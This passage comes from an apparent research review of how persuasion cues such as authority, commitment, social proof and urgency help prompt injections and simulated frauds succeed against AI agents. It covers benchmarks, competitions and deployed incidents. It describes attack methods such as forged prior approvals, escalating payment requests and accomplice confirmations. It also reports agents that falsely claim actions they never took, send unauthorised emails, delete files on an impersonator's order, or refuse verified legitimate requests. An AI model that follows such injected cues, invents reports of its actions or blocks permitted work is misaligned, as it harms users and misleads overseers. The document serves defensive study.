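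Agents also seem to have complied more often when the planted request was close to their task. An agent asked to find and summarise a financial report would also send it to a supposed regulator, but an agent asked to draft a thank-you email never added a secret recipient. Rashidi did not vary closeness separately. In five of the 20 situations, the authority wording never succeeded, wherever the message appeared in the agent's work.

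Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the authority message. In the 20 trials with the message in the first tool's output, it saw the message in 11 and missed it in the other 9 because it didn't use any tools.

A much larger comparison found a much smaller effect of authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) generated 4,200 pairs of business emails for *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. The emails in each pair differed in one clause. One email claimed that the recipient's email assistant already had permission to reply, for instance under a company policy, and the other said that a reply from the assistant would be fine. The user had asked only for a summary, so the agent should not have replied to either.

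Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission and 49.8% of the others. The 4.2-point lift is probably real, since the margin of error is about 2 points, but the agent replied to about half of the emails even without the claim. A version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection did worse, replying to 88.2% of the emails with the claim and 85.1% of those without it. The emails without the claim also invited a reply, so these figures measure what a claim of permission adds to an invitation. The lift over an email with no invitation could be larger.

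The results for commitment are more striking. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026), a small open model, Qwen3-4B, prepared briefings with help from other agents, one of which was trying to mislead it. The user had not approved releasing the briefing. When the misleading agent reminded the model of an earlier agreement to help with the work, the model asked to release the briefing in 58 of 60 cases. It did so in 26 of 60 cases, 53 percentage points less often, when the same agreement was in its history but nobody appealed to it.

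As in the chat experiments, though, the apparent effect depends on the choice of control. With no earlier agreement, the model asked to release the briefing in all 60 cases, so an attacker would have done at least as well by never seeking one. The agreement seems to have made the model more careful, perhaps because it included a promise to mark claims as verified only when there was evidence. The reminder then removed most of that caution. The control message also included a request to judge the proposal on its merits, which may have lowered the control rate further.

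Boots also tested authority by having the misleading agent claim to be the verification coordinator. This made no difference, but the test could hardly have shown one, because under both wordings the model never marked unsupported claims as verified and always asked for the unauthorised release.

### Attacks that may not claim authority or set deadlines

Researchers can also test whether a cue matters by forbidding it and seeing whether attacks still work. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian did this with an automated attacker, a language model that wrote an email, received feedback from a second model that judged it, and tried again. The target was an email agent whose user had asked only for information, such as a summary. The attacker had three separate series of up to 15 attempts in each of 150 situations, and it succeeded in a situation if any attempt got the agent to send an email.

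At first the attacker could claim authority freely. Its most common strategy was to quote a forged earlier message in which the user said that the assistant handled such requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of the situations, compared with 0.67% with the original emails. Without further changes, 92.6% of the best emails also worked on Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4.

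Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then barred the attacker from claiming that a manager, a policy or the user had approved the action, and from setting explicit deadlines. The attacker could still argue that silence would harm the user or that someone was waiting for an answer. These attacks rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but they reached a 79.0% success rate on GPT-5.2. In one case, the user had asked for a summary of messages about conferences. A message from an organiser said that the user was busy all day and that their place on a panel would go to someone else unless it was confirmed. The agent sent the confirmation after the attacker had rewritten the message several times.

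So an attacker doesn't always need a claim of authority or a stated deadline. But the 79% figure overstates how well the attacks worked without them, because the attacker sometimes broke its rules and implied that the user had agreed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian treat this part of their study as qualitative. The attacker also had up to 45 attempts per situation, whereas the emails with forged approval reached 89.3% on the same model without being adapted to it. Forged approval therefore seems to make an attack much easier, even if it isn't essential.

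Urgency remained despite the ban, because the instructions encouraged the attacker to imply time pressure. Some successful emails also used social proof, one of Cialdini's principles, by mentioning that other department heads had already confirmed.

The same study also measured how often agents overstep without an attacker. In 100 situations, a colleague's email made one request that the agent could carry out and another that needed the user's approval, such as confirming a commitment to a supplier. GPT-5.2 emailed the outside contact in 65% of them. When the user stated that outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12%. This 53-point drop was considerably larger than the change that a claim of permission produced on Llama.

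### Shopping agents

Experiments on shopping agents usually include a proper control, because a researcher can show the same product with and without an endorsement. But the outcome they measure is less serious than an unsafe action. A user who asks an agent to buy a toaster has authorised it to choose one, so an agent that picks the wrong toaster because of a "best seller" label is still acting within its authority. An agent can also reasonably consider a genuine expert recommendation.

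*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough of these experiments and introduced a test system called ABxLab. Agents running on 17 models chose between two similar products in an online shop. The researchers either added one of ten short notices to one of the products or added no notice. Two notices used authority, two used social proof and two used scarcity, while the other four offered incentives such as free shipping or mentioned a drawback. Thirty people each made 50 choices of the same kind.

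A notice raised people's likelihood of choosing the product by 9.9 points on average. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are much more easily swayed than people, but for the notices this depends on the model and the products. For the products that people also saw, notices had a larger effect on eight models than on people and a smaller effect on nine, ranging from −4.0 points for GPT-4o mini to 37.2 for Claude Sonnet 4. Effects grew when the two products had equal ratings and prices, reaching 62.1 points for GPT-4o, but that version wasn't tested on people. Following the notice may be a sensible way to choose between products that are otherwise equal.

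The effect of notices based on the same principle depended on their exact wording. The authority notice that named Wirecutter, a review site, had the largest effect of all ten notices, while the other authority notice, a recommendation from unnamed experts, did not make the top three. The user's preferences mattered even more. When the researchers told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of the notices almost disappeared.

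Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested false credentials, among other tactics, in a simulated market where customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses described themselves honestly, while others invented awards or thousands of satisfied customers, or warned that their rivals were unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. Two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid a business more often when it claimed awards or popularity. Ordinary prompt injection, whose only social cue was a false system instruction, often led the weaker models to send all their payments to the attacker.

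Response speed had a larger effect than any of these tactics, including invented awards. Agents accepted the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never accepted the third.

### When a recommendation leads to an unsafe action

Manipulating a search agent can lead to unsafe actions, because people may follow its advice about health, money or the law. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) planted false pages among real search results for 44 questions and counted how often 13 models recommended the attacker's product or service. A single page with forged institutional credentials succeeded 14.2% of the time. The rate was 24.8% for three pages from apparently unrelated sources that all praised the product, and 37.2% for a set that combined credentials with agreement. Hidden instructions to the agent succeeded only 0.3% of the time.

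The authority attack used one page and the social-proof attack used three, so the comparison doesn't show that social proof is more effective. Chen and colleagues varied the number of pages on Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model. Attacks with one, two and three different sources succeeded 39%, 55% and 77% of the time, while repeating the page with forged credentials made little difference. The model was therefore responding to agreement between sources and not just to repetition of the claim. Agreement between independent sources is normally good evidence, but the agent wrongly treated these sources as independent.

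In another test, the agent's recommendation was itself a risky step. Chen and colleagues asked two models which add-on to install so that an agent could do jobs such as handling payroll, and planted three pages recommending an add-on that did not exist. GPT-5.4 mini gave the exact command to install it in all 10 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in all 10, but it was also too cautious to give a useful answer in any of the 10 cases without planted pages. Both models behaved much the same under the other kinds of attack, including those with no false consensus, so it is hard to attribute GPT-5.4 mini's failures to social proof.

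In the main test, GPT-5.4 mini was one of the safest models, recommending the attacker's product in only 0.8% of cases. A defender relying on that figure would have wrongly expected it to be careful about installing software. Resistance to false product endorsements evidently does not always carry over to actions that can do more damage, and the shopping experiments, though better controlled, may be a poor guide to which cues produce unsafe actions.

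## Simulated fraud conversations with agents

A fraudster in a conversation can answer an agent's refusal with a new story, whereas a planted message has only one chance to persuade the agent. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents resist such fraudsters. In its Social Engineering Attack Benchmark, a model plays a fraudster who messages someone's personal assistant, an agent that can spend simulated money and look up its user's passwords.

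### How SEA works

SEA has 160 tasks in Chinese and 160 in English. Each language has five scenarios in each of eight areas, such as payments, work, travel and smart-home devices, and each scenario comes in four levels of difficulty:

- Level 1: the fraudster knows almost nothing about the user. The agent can check the story, for example by calling a relative, who truthfully denies it.
- Level 2: the fraudster knows basic facts, such as relatives' names, and the agent can still check.
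- Level 3: the fraudster knows private details, such as medical results and recent transfers, and the agent can't reach anyone.
- Level 4: the fraudster knows the same details, and accomplices answer the agent's calls and confirm the story.

GPT-5.4 plays both the fraudster and the accomplices. It can only send messages, so it cannot change the agent's instructions or tamper with its tools. It begins with small talk, introduces a problem and then makes its requests. If the agent refuses, it may switch from urgency to an emotional appeal, and it stops after five refusals in a row.

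He and colleagues measured the attack success rate, counting an attack as successful if the agent lost money or leaked sensitive information. They also recorded how much money the agent lost, what share of checkable claims it checked, how long it took to recognise the fraud, and how often it falsely claimed to have done something.

In one English task at level 3, the fraudster poses as the user's mother and says his father is in hospital. She first asks for $50 for parking and food, then for medicine and a taxi, and later for $500 through a fake billing page and the user's login for a medical website. The story combines family ties (unity), urgency, the authority of a hospital and growing requests (commitment). SEA has no matched control that leaves out one of these cues, so we can't attribute its success rates to a single cue.

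### How often the fraud succeeded

He and colleagues ran every task in two versions. In one, the fraudster used only social engineering. In the other, its messages also included direct commands to the model, such as to ignore its safety rules. They tested GPT-6 only on the Chinese tasks.

| Model | Chinese | Chinese, with commands | English | English, with commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | – | – |
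| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2% | 66.2% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 27.5% |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 58.1% | 70.6% | 39.4% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 53.7% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 75.6% | 76.9% | 75.0% | 78.8% |
| Seed 2.0 | 79.4% | 85.6% | 94.4% | 88.8% |
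| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

GPT-6's low rate may not hold in English. GPT-5.4 did almost as well on the Chinese tasks, but fraud succeeded against it more than twice as often on the English ones.

The success rate also counts a small payment the same as a large one, so it hides large differences in harm. On the Chinese tasks, fraud succeeded four to five times as often against Qwen3-8B as against GPT-5.4, but Qwen3-8B lost about 67 times as much money (an average of ¥3,536 per task, compared with ¥53).

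### From small payments to large ones

In a Chinese version of the hospital story, GLM-5 made six payments that grew from ¥50 to ¥5,000, totaling ¥10,250. He et al. repeatedly found that a trivial first payment led to much larger ones. This looks like the foot-in-the-door effect in people, which Cialdini's commitment principle is supposed to explain.

But He and colleagues think the agents judged each request separately and lost track of the growing total. Commitment would make an agent more willing to pay again because of its earlier payments, whereas on their account the agent gives those payments too little weight. A researcher could test this by having the fraudster ask for ¥5,000 straight away in an otherwise similar conversation.

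SEA includes only a rough version of that test. The best set of frauds designed by language models succeeded 31.3% of the time against Qwen3-8B, compared with 84.3% for the human-designed frauds. The model-written frauds often demanded a large sum at once, but they also cited facts missing from the user's profile and used obviously fake web addresses. Any of these faults could have revealed the fraud.

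*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) provides some evidence from banking that agents overlook what happened earlier in a conversation. It includes attacks in which a caller first fails a check or reveals something suspicious, then makes a request that would have been fine without that history. For example, the caller admits that some money belongs to other people and later asks for a routine transfer between accounts with the same owner. Each of four agents handled only 4 to 9 of 17 such attacks safely. The exact figures are uncertain because each agent tried each attack only once and a language model graded the results.

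*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that SEA lacks. Six models acted as customer-service agents for an online shop. A written policy forbade what a simulated customer wanted, such as moving a gift-card balance to a new email address without approval. The customer tried different approaches to the same 153 tasks. In an additional set of tasks, the customer made an honest, unrelated request before the attack.

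| Customer's approach | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| No set tactic | 20.5% |
| Gradual shift from a harmless topic | 20.3% |
| Logical argument | 21.0% |
| Small commitments first | 25.2% |
| Scripted story with several tactics | 39.3% |
| Unrelated honest request, then a scripted attack | 56.3% |

Asking for small commitments first raised failures by 4.7 points over having no set tactic. The method was adapted from *Foot-In-The-Door* (2025), a study of chat models. The increase was 11.8 points on Mistral Large 3 and zero on GPT-5.6 Sol. The average increase is just outside the margin of error if we treat every run as independent, but the real uncertainty is larger because the 153 tasks are nine versions of each of 17 stories, with names and order numbers changed. The customer with no set tactic could also start with small requests, which may have hidden some of the effect. Even so,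 the increase is far below the 36 points that commitment added in the chat experiments by Meincke and colleagues.

The honest request made a much bigger difference. In these tasks, the customer might first ask the agent to add an approved person to collect an order, which the policy allowed, and then attempt an unrelated fraud. The failure rate was higher than for the scripted stories alone on all six models, and by 17 points overall. *TACT-Bench* also counts it as a failure when the agent resists the fraud but doesn't complete the permitted alternative. Such cases probably aren't the main reason for the increase, because explicit refusals also fell by about 18 points.

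A longer conversation doesn't seem to explain it either. On two models, spreading the attack over more messages made the conversations about as long, but the agents failed 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% after an honest request. Hashemi Rad and colleagues conclude that the honest request builds trust. The request may resemble Freedman and Fraser's petition, which made householders more willing to accept a billboard on another subject. But in Jordan's chat experiment, a harmless first question made every model less compliant, so a friendly exchange doesn't always help an attacker. A useful control would be an honest conversation in which the customer asks for nothing. If failures rose just as much, granting a request would not be the cause.

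### Agents rarely checked the story

The agents in SEA had instructions to verify suspicious requests independently before acting. On the Chinese tasks, they checked an average of about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked. DeepSeek v4 checked the most, at 31.6%, yet fraud succeeded against it 75% of the time. GPT-6 checked 13.8%, so the low rate of successful fraud against it apparently came from general caution rather than from checking claims.

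Attack success rose sharply at level 3, when the agent could no longer reach anyone. He and colleagues conclude that being able to check is the main defence. That may be too strong, because level 3 also gave the fraudster more private information and raised the number of planned requests from 1–3 to 5–8. An attack counts as successful after a single payment, so the extra requests alone could raise the success rate. Agents also seldom checked when they could, so it is odd that losing this ability would matter so much, though a single telephone call can expose a fraud.

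The success rate jumped much less in a second benchmark from the same laboratory, *Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It gave the fraudster forged images, documents, websites and videos, and tested seven newer models on 608 tasks. The models checked between 46% and 82% of checkable claims, depending on the model and language, and attacks succeeded between 7.1% and 34.5% of the time. The overall success rate rose only from 18.2% at level 2 to 19.9% at level 3, then to 27.4% at level 4, where accomplices supported the story.

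The rise at level 4 bears on social proof, because the agent hears the same claim from several people. All seven models did worse when accomplices were present. Chen and colleagues found something similar with planted web pages that agreed with each other. In one level-4 conversation in SEA, DeepSeek v4 contacted all five people or services it could use to check the hospital story. Accomplices controlled all five, and the agent sent $6,550. A careful person who called five contacts and got the same answer might well have paid too, so this failure is weak evidence that agents are more gullible than people.

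Forged evidence can also deceive agents that check claims, even when the fraudster has no accomplices. For 86 scenarios, *Multimodal-SEA* compared attacks with and without the images and other forged material in the fraudster's messages. With the material included, agents checked more claims (65.1% versus 54.7%), but attacks also succeeded more often (29.2% versus 19.9%). In a travel scam, GPT-5.6 Sol compared a screenshot, a brochure, an app and a website, all supplied by the fraudster, and took their matching details as support for the offer.

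### Workplace fraud in Chinese and English

Workplace frauds in SEA succeeded 31.7% of the time in Chinese and 65.0% in English, the largest difference that He and colleagues report for any area. Travel frauds succeeded 40.3% of the time in Chinese and 56.0% in English, while success rates for frauds involving payments or home devices differed by less than five percentage points. Agents may defer more to a boss who writes in English, and He and colleagues suggest that responses to workplace authority depend on language and culture.

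The tasks don't test that directly. The designers wrote them separately for each language, with different characters, apps and patterns of escalation, so the English workplace stories may be more convincing. Across the ten models tested on both sets, the average success rate was nearly the same, at 57.6% in Chinese and 59.8% in English. Some models, such as Gemini 3.1, were safer in English, while others, such as GPT-5.4, were safer in Chinese.

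*Multimodal-SEA* found the opposite overall, with attacks succeeding 23.3% of the time in Chinese and 17.4% in English. Success rates were higher in Chinese in 12 of 14 areas, with the largest gap in social conversations. Its researchers also wrote the Chinese and English tasks separately, and they warn against attributing the difference to language or culture alone. Translating the same workplace fraud into both languages, with the same sender's rank and request, would show whether authority works differently in each.

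### Social pressure and injected commands

Adding commands to the fraudster's messages had opposite effects on different models. On the Chinese tasks, the fraudster's success rate against GPT-5.4 rose by about 51 points, and GPT-6, Kimi 2.5 and MiniMax 2.7 also became clearly more vulnerable. The rate against Claude Opus 4.6 fell by about 19 points. It also fell for Gemini 3.1 and GLM-5, but by amounts within the margin of error for 160 tasks. In English, the rate against GLM-5 fell from 53.7% to 23.8%.

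He and colleagues suggest that the commands alerted Claude to the attack. This would resemble people recognising a sales tactic, except that Claude would be recognising an attack aimed at language models. It also means that Claude's resistance to injected commands protected it less against a polite fraudster who used none.

He and colleagues call resistance to social pressure and resistance to commands two independent abilities. The Chinese results don't fully support this, because the four models most vulnerable to ordinary fraud were also the four most vulnerable when the fraudster added commands. Some overlap was inevitable, since the version with commands still contained the whole social attack, but "partly separate" describes the two abilities better than "independent".

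Commands could also make an attack less profitable. Qwen3-8B's average loss fell from ¥3,536 to ¥891 when the fraudster used commands, although the success rate barely changed. He et al. say the commands interrupted the gradual build-up, so agents either paid a small amount early or refused. The more resistant OpenAI models, however, lost more money with the commands than without them.

### What safety prompts and training changed

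He and colleagues added five rules to the instructions for GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. These included verifying the requester's identity before any transfer and putting verification ahead of urgency. On the Chinese tasks, the success rate fell from 18.1% to 0.6% for GPT-5.4 and from 61.8% to 36.9% for GLM-5. On the English tasks, GPT-5.4's rate fell from 43.1% to 16.3%.

The rules protected GPT-5.4 less against commands. When the fraudster used commands, attacks still succeeded 45.0% of the time in Chinese and 70.6% in English. A developer who tested the rules only against ordinary fraud in Chinese would have thought the problem was almost solved.

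The rules also changed how often agents falsely claimed to have acted. A typical false claim was that the agent had called the police. GLM-5 made 187 such claims on the Chinese tasks without the rules and 221 with them, even though it also did more real checking with the rules. GPT-5.4's count fell from 64 to 52. The count misses some falsehoods because it covers only actions that need a tool. In the hospital conversation, GLM-5 wrote as if it were the user and said it had reached the hospital and was looking for a parking space, but He et al. recorded no false claims of action in that conversation.

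Low attack success can also mean that an agent refuses nearly everything. To measure this, He and colleagues gave the agents legitimate requests from real contacts, with checks that would confirm each one. These are the results for the 40 Chinese requests:

| Agent | Completed | Completed after checking | Refused although a check confirmed the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 12.5% | 45.0% |
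| GPT-5.4 with safety rules | 27.5% | 27.5% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5 | 100.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5 with safety rules | 90.0% | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 87.5% | 77.5% | 5.0% |

With the rules, GLM-5 checked before paying and still completed most requests. GPT-5.4 was already refusing many legitimate requests, and the rules made it refuse more, so its resistance to fraud is weak evidence of whether it can recognise persuasion. This test did not include GPT-6, so its low rate could reflect the same caution. Newer models also refuse legitimate requests. In *Multimodal-SEA*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded only 7.1% of the time, but it refused 32.1% of legitimate requests.

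In training, GPT-5.4 invented frauds and improved them after each attempt, while Qwen3-8B practised resisting them. Qwen3-8B was rewarded for checking claims and penalised for dangerous actions such as transferring money. On the Chinese tasks, attack success fell from 84.3% to 38.8% and false claims fell from 120 to 37 (last row of the table). GPT-5.4 also played the fraudster in the test, so the improvement may be smaller against other fraudsters.

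Safety rules about actions may also protect an agent against a cue even when the agent believes the story behind it. When the researchers added explicit rules for GPT-5.6 Sol in *Multimodal-SEA*, attack success on the Chinese tasks fell from 34.8% to 10.8%, but the share of forged material the model failed to identify rose from 50.4% to 63.5%.

### Tactics tested separately

Few tests of agents in conversation vary one tactic at a time. *TACT-Bench* did this for tone, by making a polite customer commanding while keeping the facts and goal the same. The clearest effect was on Mistral Large 3, whose failure rate rose by 6.5 points, but with 153 tasks in each version this could be chance. The sellers in *Magentic Marketplace* also used one tactic at a time, but only in fixed descriptions, so the results don't show how an agent responds when a seller changes tactics after a refusal.

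The other evidence suggests that open pressure is often easier to resist than a request that looks routine. In Pai and Xian's banking attacks, agents safely handled six to eight of the nine that used false authority, urgency, secrecy or sympathy, but only one or two of the nine that involved money mules, people who move stolen money through their own accounts. The two types of attack also differ in what the agent has to notice about the accounts, so the gap doesn't measure how well the persuasion worked.

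*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) found a similar pattern using single emails. Agents missed phishing more often when an email presented its request as part of work already under way, which the paper classed as commitment, and less often when it used urgency. When the researchers changed one set of email-generating instructions to use authority and urgency instead of commitment, GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 25% to 100% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 67% to 100%. Neither model complied with any of the new emails, but they had complied with only 17% and 8% of the originals, respectively. These rates are consistent with batches of about a dozen emails, so the fall in compliance may represent only one or two messages per model. Mentioning shared work also makes an email more relevant to its reader, which may matter more than any pressure to be consistent.

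Reciprocity and liking have been tested even less in conversations with agents. In pilot tests on chat models, *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) found that appeals to an earlier favour succeeded about 7% of the time and flattery about 5%. Those models had no tools, so the figures may not apply to an agent deciding whether to send money.

The SEA, *Multimodal-SEA*, *TACT-Bench* and *FraudBench* tests had no human targets. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) has far more conversations (18,648), but a language model plays the victim in those too. Giving people the same simulated phone, money and fraudster would show whether they also pay in growing instalments, and whether a call to an accomplice reassures them as much as it does an agent.

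## Evidence from deployed agents

The fraudster in SEA was a language model working from the researchers' scenarios. People who attack deployed systems choose their own cues, so reports of these attacks show what attackers consider worth trying. But the reports rarely include a matched control or count failed attempts, so they can't show how often a cue works or how much it raises the success rate.

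### A business email that worked half the time

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), early injections could be as simple as adding instructions for visiting AI agents to a Wikipedia page. Models have become less likely to follow such instructions, and OpenAI finds that the most effective attacks on real systems increasingly resemble social engineering.

Its example is an email that outside security researchers reported in 2025. The email opens with a pleasantry and follows up on restructuring papers supposedly mentioned by the recipient in a meeting the week before. It lists routine tasks, one of which involves an employee's name and address. It then states that the recipient's AI assistant is fully authorised to process employee profiles, and asks the assistant to submit the details to what it calls a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked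 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails and check every source about the process for new employees.

Authority is the clearest of Cialdini's principles in the email, which claims authorisation and refers to compliance. Mentioning last week's meeting resembles commitment, since it presents the request as a continuation of something the recipient started, though the agent had agreed to nothing. The friendly opening might count as liking. The email sets a deadline, but only for a harmless task about job descriptions. It offers no favour and mentions nobody else who has complied.

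Most of the email is plausible office detail, which may matter more than any of these cues. The user had asked for everything about new employees, so looking up an employee's record would have seemed like part of the task. If the user had asked for a summary of travel bookings, the same email might have failed. This fits the experiments on planted text, in which requests close to the agent's task tended to succeed more often. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email test, by comparison, a claim of permission added only about four points.

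The 50% figure therefore describes one email paired with one user request that suited it, and OpenAI doesn't say how many tests the figure is based on. It also doesn't report testing the same email without the claim of authorisation, or with an unrelated task.

OpenAI bases its broader claim about the trend on its own experience and publishes no counts. Outside researchers have more reason to report an attack that worked than one that failed. OpenAI also says that most attempts it knows of to extract secrets from ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. Training alone could also produce the trend. If models learn to ignore bare commands, a larger share of the successful attacks will involve social engineering, even if social engineering works no better than before.

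### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

OpenAI doesn't expect filters to solve the problem. A filter for malicious text usually misses an email like this one, because it would have to detect a lie, often without the facts needed to check it. The company compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker and some of the lies will work, so the employer caps refunds and flags suspicious messages.

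To apply this to software, OpenAI looks for a source combined with a sink. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the example, the source is the email and the sink is the ability to send data to an outside address. A safeguard called Safe Url detects when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

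This defence works the same way whether the attacker used authority, flattery or a string of odd characters, so its designers don't need to know which cues are most persuasive. The cues could matter again when the user has to confirm, because the user may find the attacker's story convincing too.

OpenAI used an earlier version of this comparison with deceived people when it updated the agent in its Atlas browser. The technology news site The Decoder objected in *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. It argued that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, whereas injection exploits a technical flaw, which is that language models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. People can learn to spot scams, but only the developer can fix the flaw, so in the site's view the comparison shifts responsibility away from OpenAI.

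In one of its own tests, OpenAI trained a language model to write prompt injections, and the model produced an email with hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office message, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter. A human assistant would be unlikely to do that, however official the email looked. After the update, the agent detected the injection and asked the user what to do.

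The flaw explains why an email can give an agent orders at all, but the email's wording may still affect which orders the agent follows. The criticism about shifting responsibility also applies less well to OpenAI's 2026 account, since setting caps and blocking transfers are the developer's job.

### Agents that people talked into bad decisions

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Their report, *Project Vend*, describes how staff talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that almost every customer qualified for its staff discount, the agent announced that it would stop offering discounts but resumed within days. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it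 too willing to grant requests. If so, staff got some of these discounts and goods just by asking.

In *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal describes a similar trial in the newspaper's newsroom, where journalists tried harder to manipulate the agent. One reporter spent more than 140 messages convincing the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and the agent made everything free. A colleague got free goods by citing a fake company rule. After Andon Labs added a second agent as chief executive, the first reporter produced forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's powers, and prices fell to zero again.

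The fake rule and the forged minutes are authority cues, but giving the machine a false identity doesn't fit any of Cialdini's principles. The article also doesn't show which approach worked best, because the journalists were playing with the machine and kept trying until something succeeded. The 140 messages also took far more effort than most phishing does.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a more deliberate attempt to find failures. Over two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of their own files. In one of the study's eleven cases, a researcher took the display name of an agent's owner. The agent noticed the impersonation in a channel they had already used, but in a new private channel it obeyed orders to delete its files and hand over administrative access. The attack relied on the owner's authority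 and worked where the agent had no history to check the name against.

In another case, a researcher rebuked an agent for naming people without their consent. The agent apologised and made larger and larger concessions, eventually agreeing to leave the server. The growing concessions resemble commitment, but guilt is not one of the seven principles. In a third case, which involved hardly any persuasion, an agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an email but forwarded the whole email, number included, when asked. As in Jordan's chat experiments, the form of the request mattered a great deal.

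The study was exploratory, and its cases were chosen to illustrate different kinds of failure. They show that these failures can happen to agents with real accounts, but not how often they happen or which cue is most dangerous.

### Which techniques attackers choose

Public competitions come closer to measuring how often attacks succeed, because organisers can keep the failures as well as the successes. In LLMail-Inject, contestants wrote emails to make a simulated email assistant act against its user, and they could revise their attacks after seeing how the assistant's defences responded. *PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a classification of how attackers construct injections, reports that 2,027 of 148,514 distinct submissions (1.4%) achieved their goal.

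Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 4,000 attack templates from the competition and 4,663 from thirteen published benchmarks. They also classified thirteen publicly disclosed attacks on real products. One attack can use several techniques:

| Technique | Benchmarks | Competition | Disclosed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and other changes to the instruction itself | 99.2% | 98.5% | 13 of 13 |
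| Imitating a trusted format, such as a system message | 35.3% | 75.6% | 5 of 13 |
| Social engineering | 29.5% | 66.6% | 2 of 13 |
| Assigning the model a role or a false situation | 13.6% | 4.3% | 2 of 13 |
| Dictating the form of the reply | 8.4% | 11.8% | 2 of 13 |
| Disguising the text, for example in code | 5.4% | 68.7% | 1 of 13 |

After one of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, the estimated share of attacks that used social engineering fell to 59.3% in the competition and 27.5% in the benchmarks. People attacking a defended assistant in the competition therefore still used social engineering about twice as often as the benchmarks did. Some benchmarks, including InjecAgent, a common test of agents that use tools, contain no social engineering, so a good score on them doesn't show whether an agent resists social cues.

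The competition figures show which techniques contestants tried, but don't match them to success rates. Contestants also had to get past programs that scanned for injections, so polite business emails may have been popular because they got past the scanner, whether or not they were more persuasive to the assistant. Most of their attacks combined several techniques, so even a success rate for social engineering would be hard to interpret.

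The social engineering category is much broader than Cialdini's principles. It includes authority, commitment and social proof, and it counts unity as a kind of social proof, flattery as a kind of emotional appeal and reciprocity as a kind of argument. It also includes threats, false facts and pretexts, which are legitimate-sounding reasons for a request. The researchers sorted the benchmark templates into ten groups by similarity. Authority was among the main techniques in three groups, which together contain 1,201 templates, and pretext was among them in one group of 117. No other kind of social engineering was a main technique in any group. Authority therefore seems to be the most common of Cialdini's principles in benchmarks, though this may simply reflect what researchers thought of writing.

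By Damianakis and Psounis's labels, none of the thirteen disclosed attacks used any of Cialdini's principles. Both attacks labelled as social engineering used a pretext. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an email presented its instructions as routine steps and asked the reader, for compliance reasons, not to mention the email. In Claudy Day, an attack on Claude, the attacker presented the request as a learning exercise.

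That result, like the counts of phishing emails, depends on how the attacks are coded. Another researcher could call an appeal to compliance an authority cue. A looser definition of social engineering would also add at least four attacks that told other false stories, such as a fake error message in Slack or a claim that the agent was in a safe test environment, bringing the total to at least six of thirteen. Security researchers demonstrated these attacks to prove that a product was vulnerable, and much of their ingenuity went into delivering or hiding the text, so the list may not resemble what criminals do.

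Injections already on the public web are even cruder. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected machines, and confirmed 15,387 injections. About 99% directly tried to replace the model's task. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, told the model to return random numbers. On ordinary web pages, the site's own operator had placed about 80% of the injections. Many of these operators wanted to protect their content or detect AI visitors, and they could spoil a crawler's results without a convincing story.

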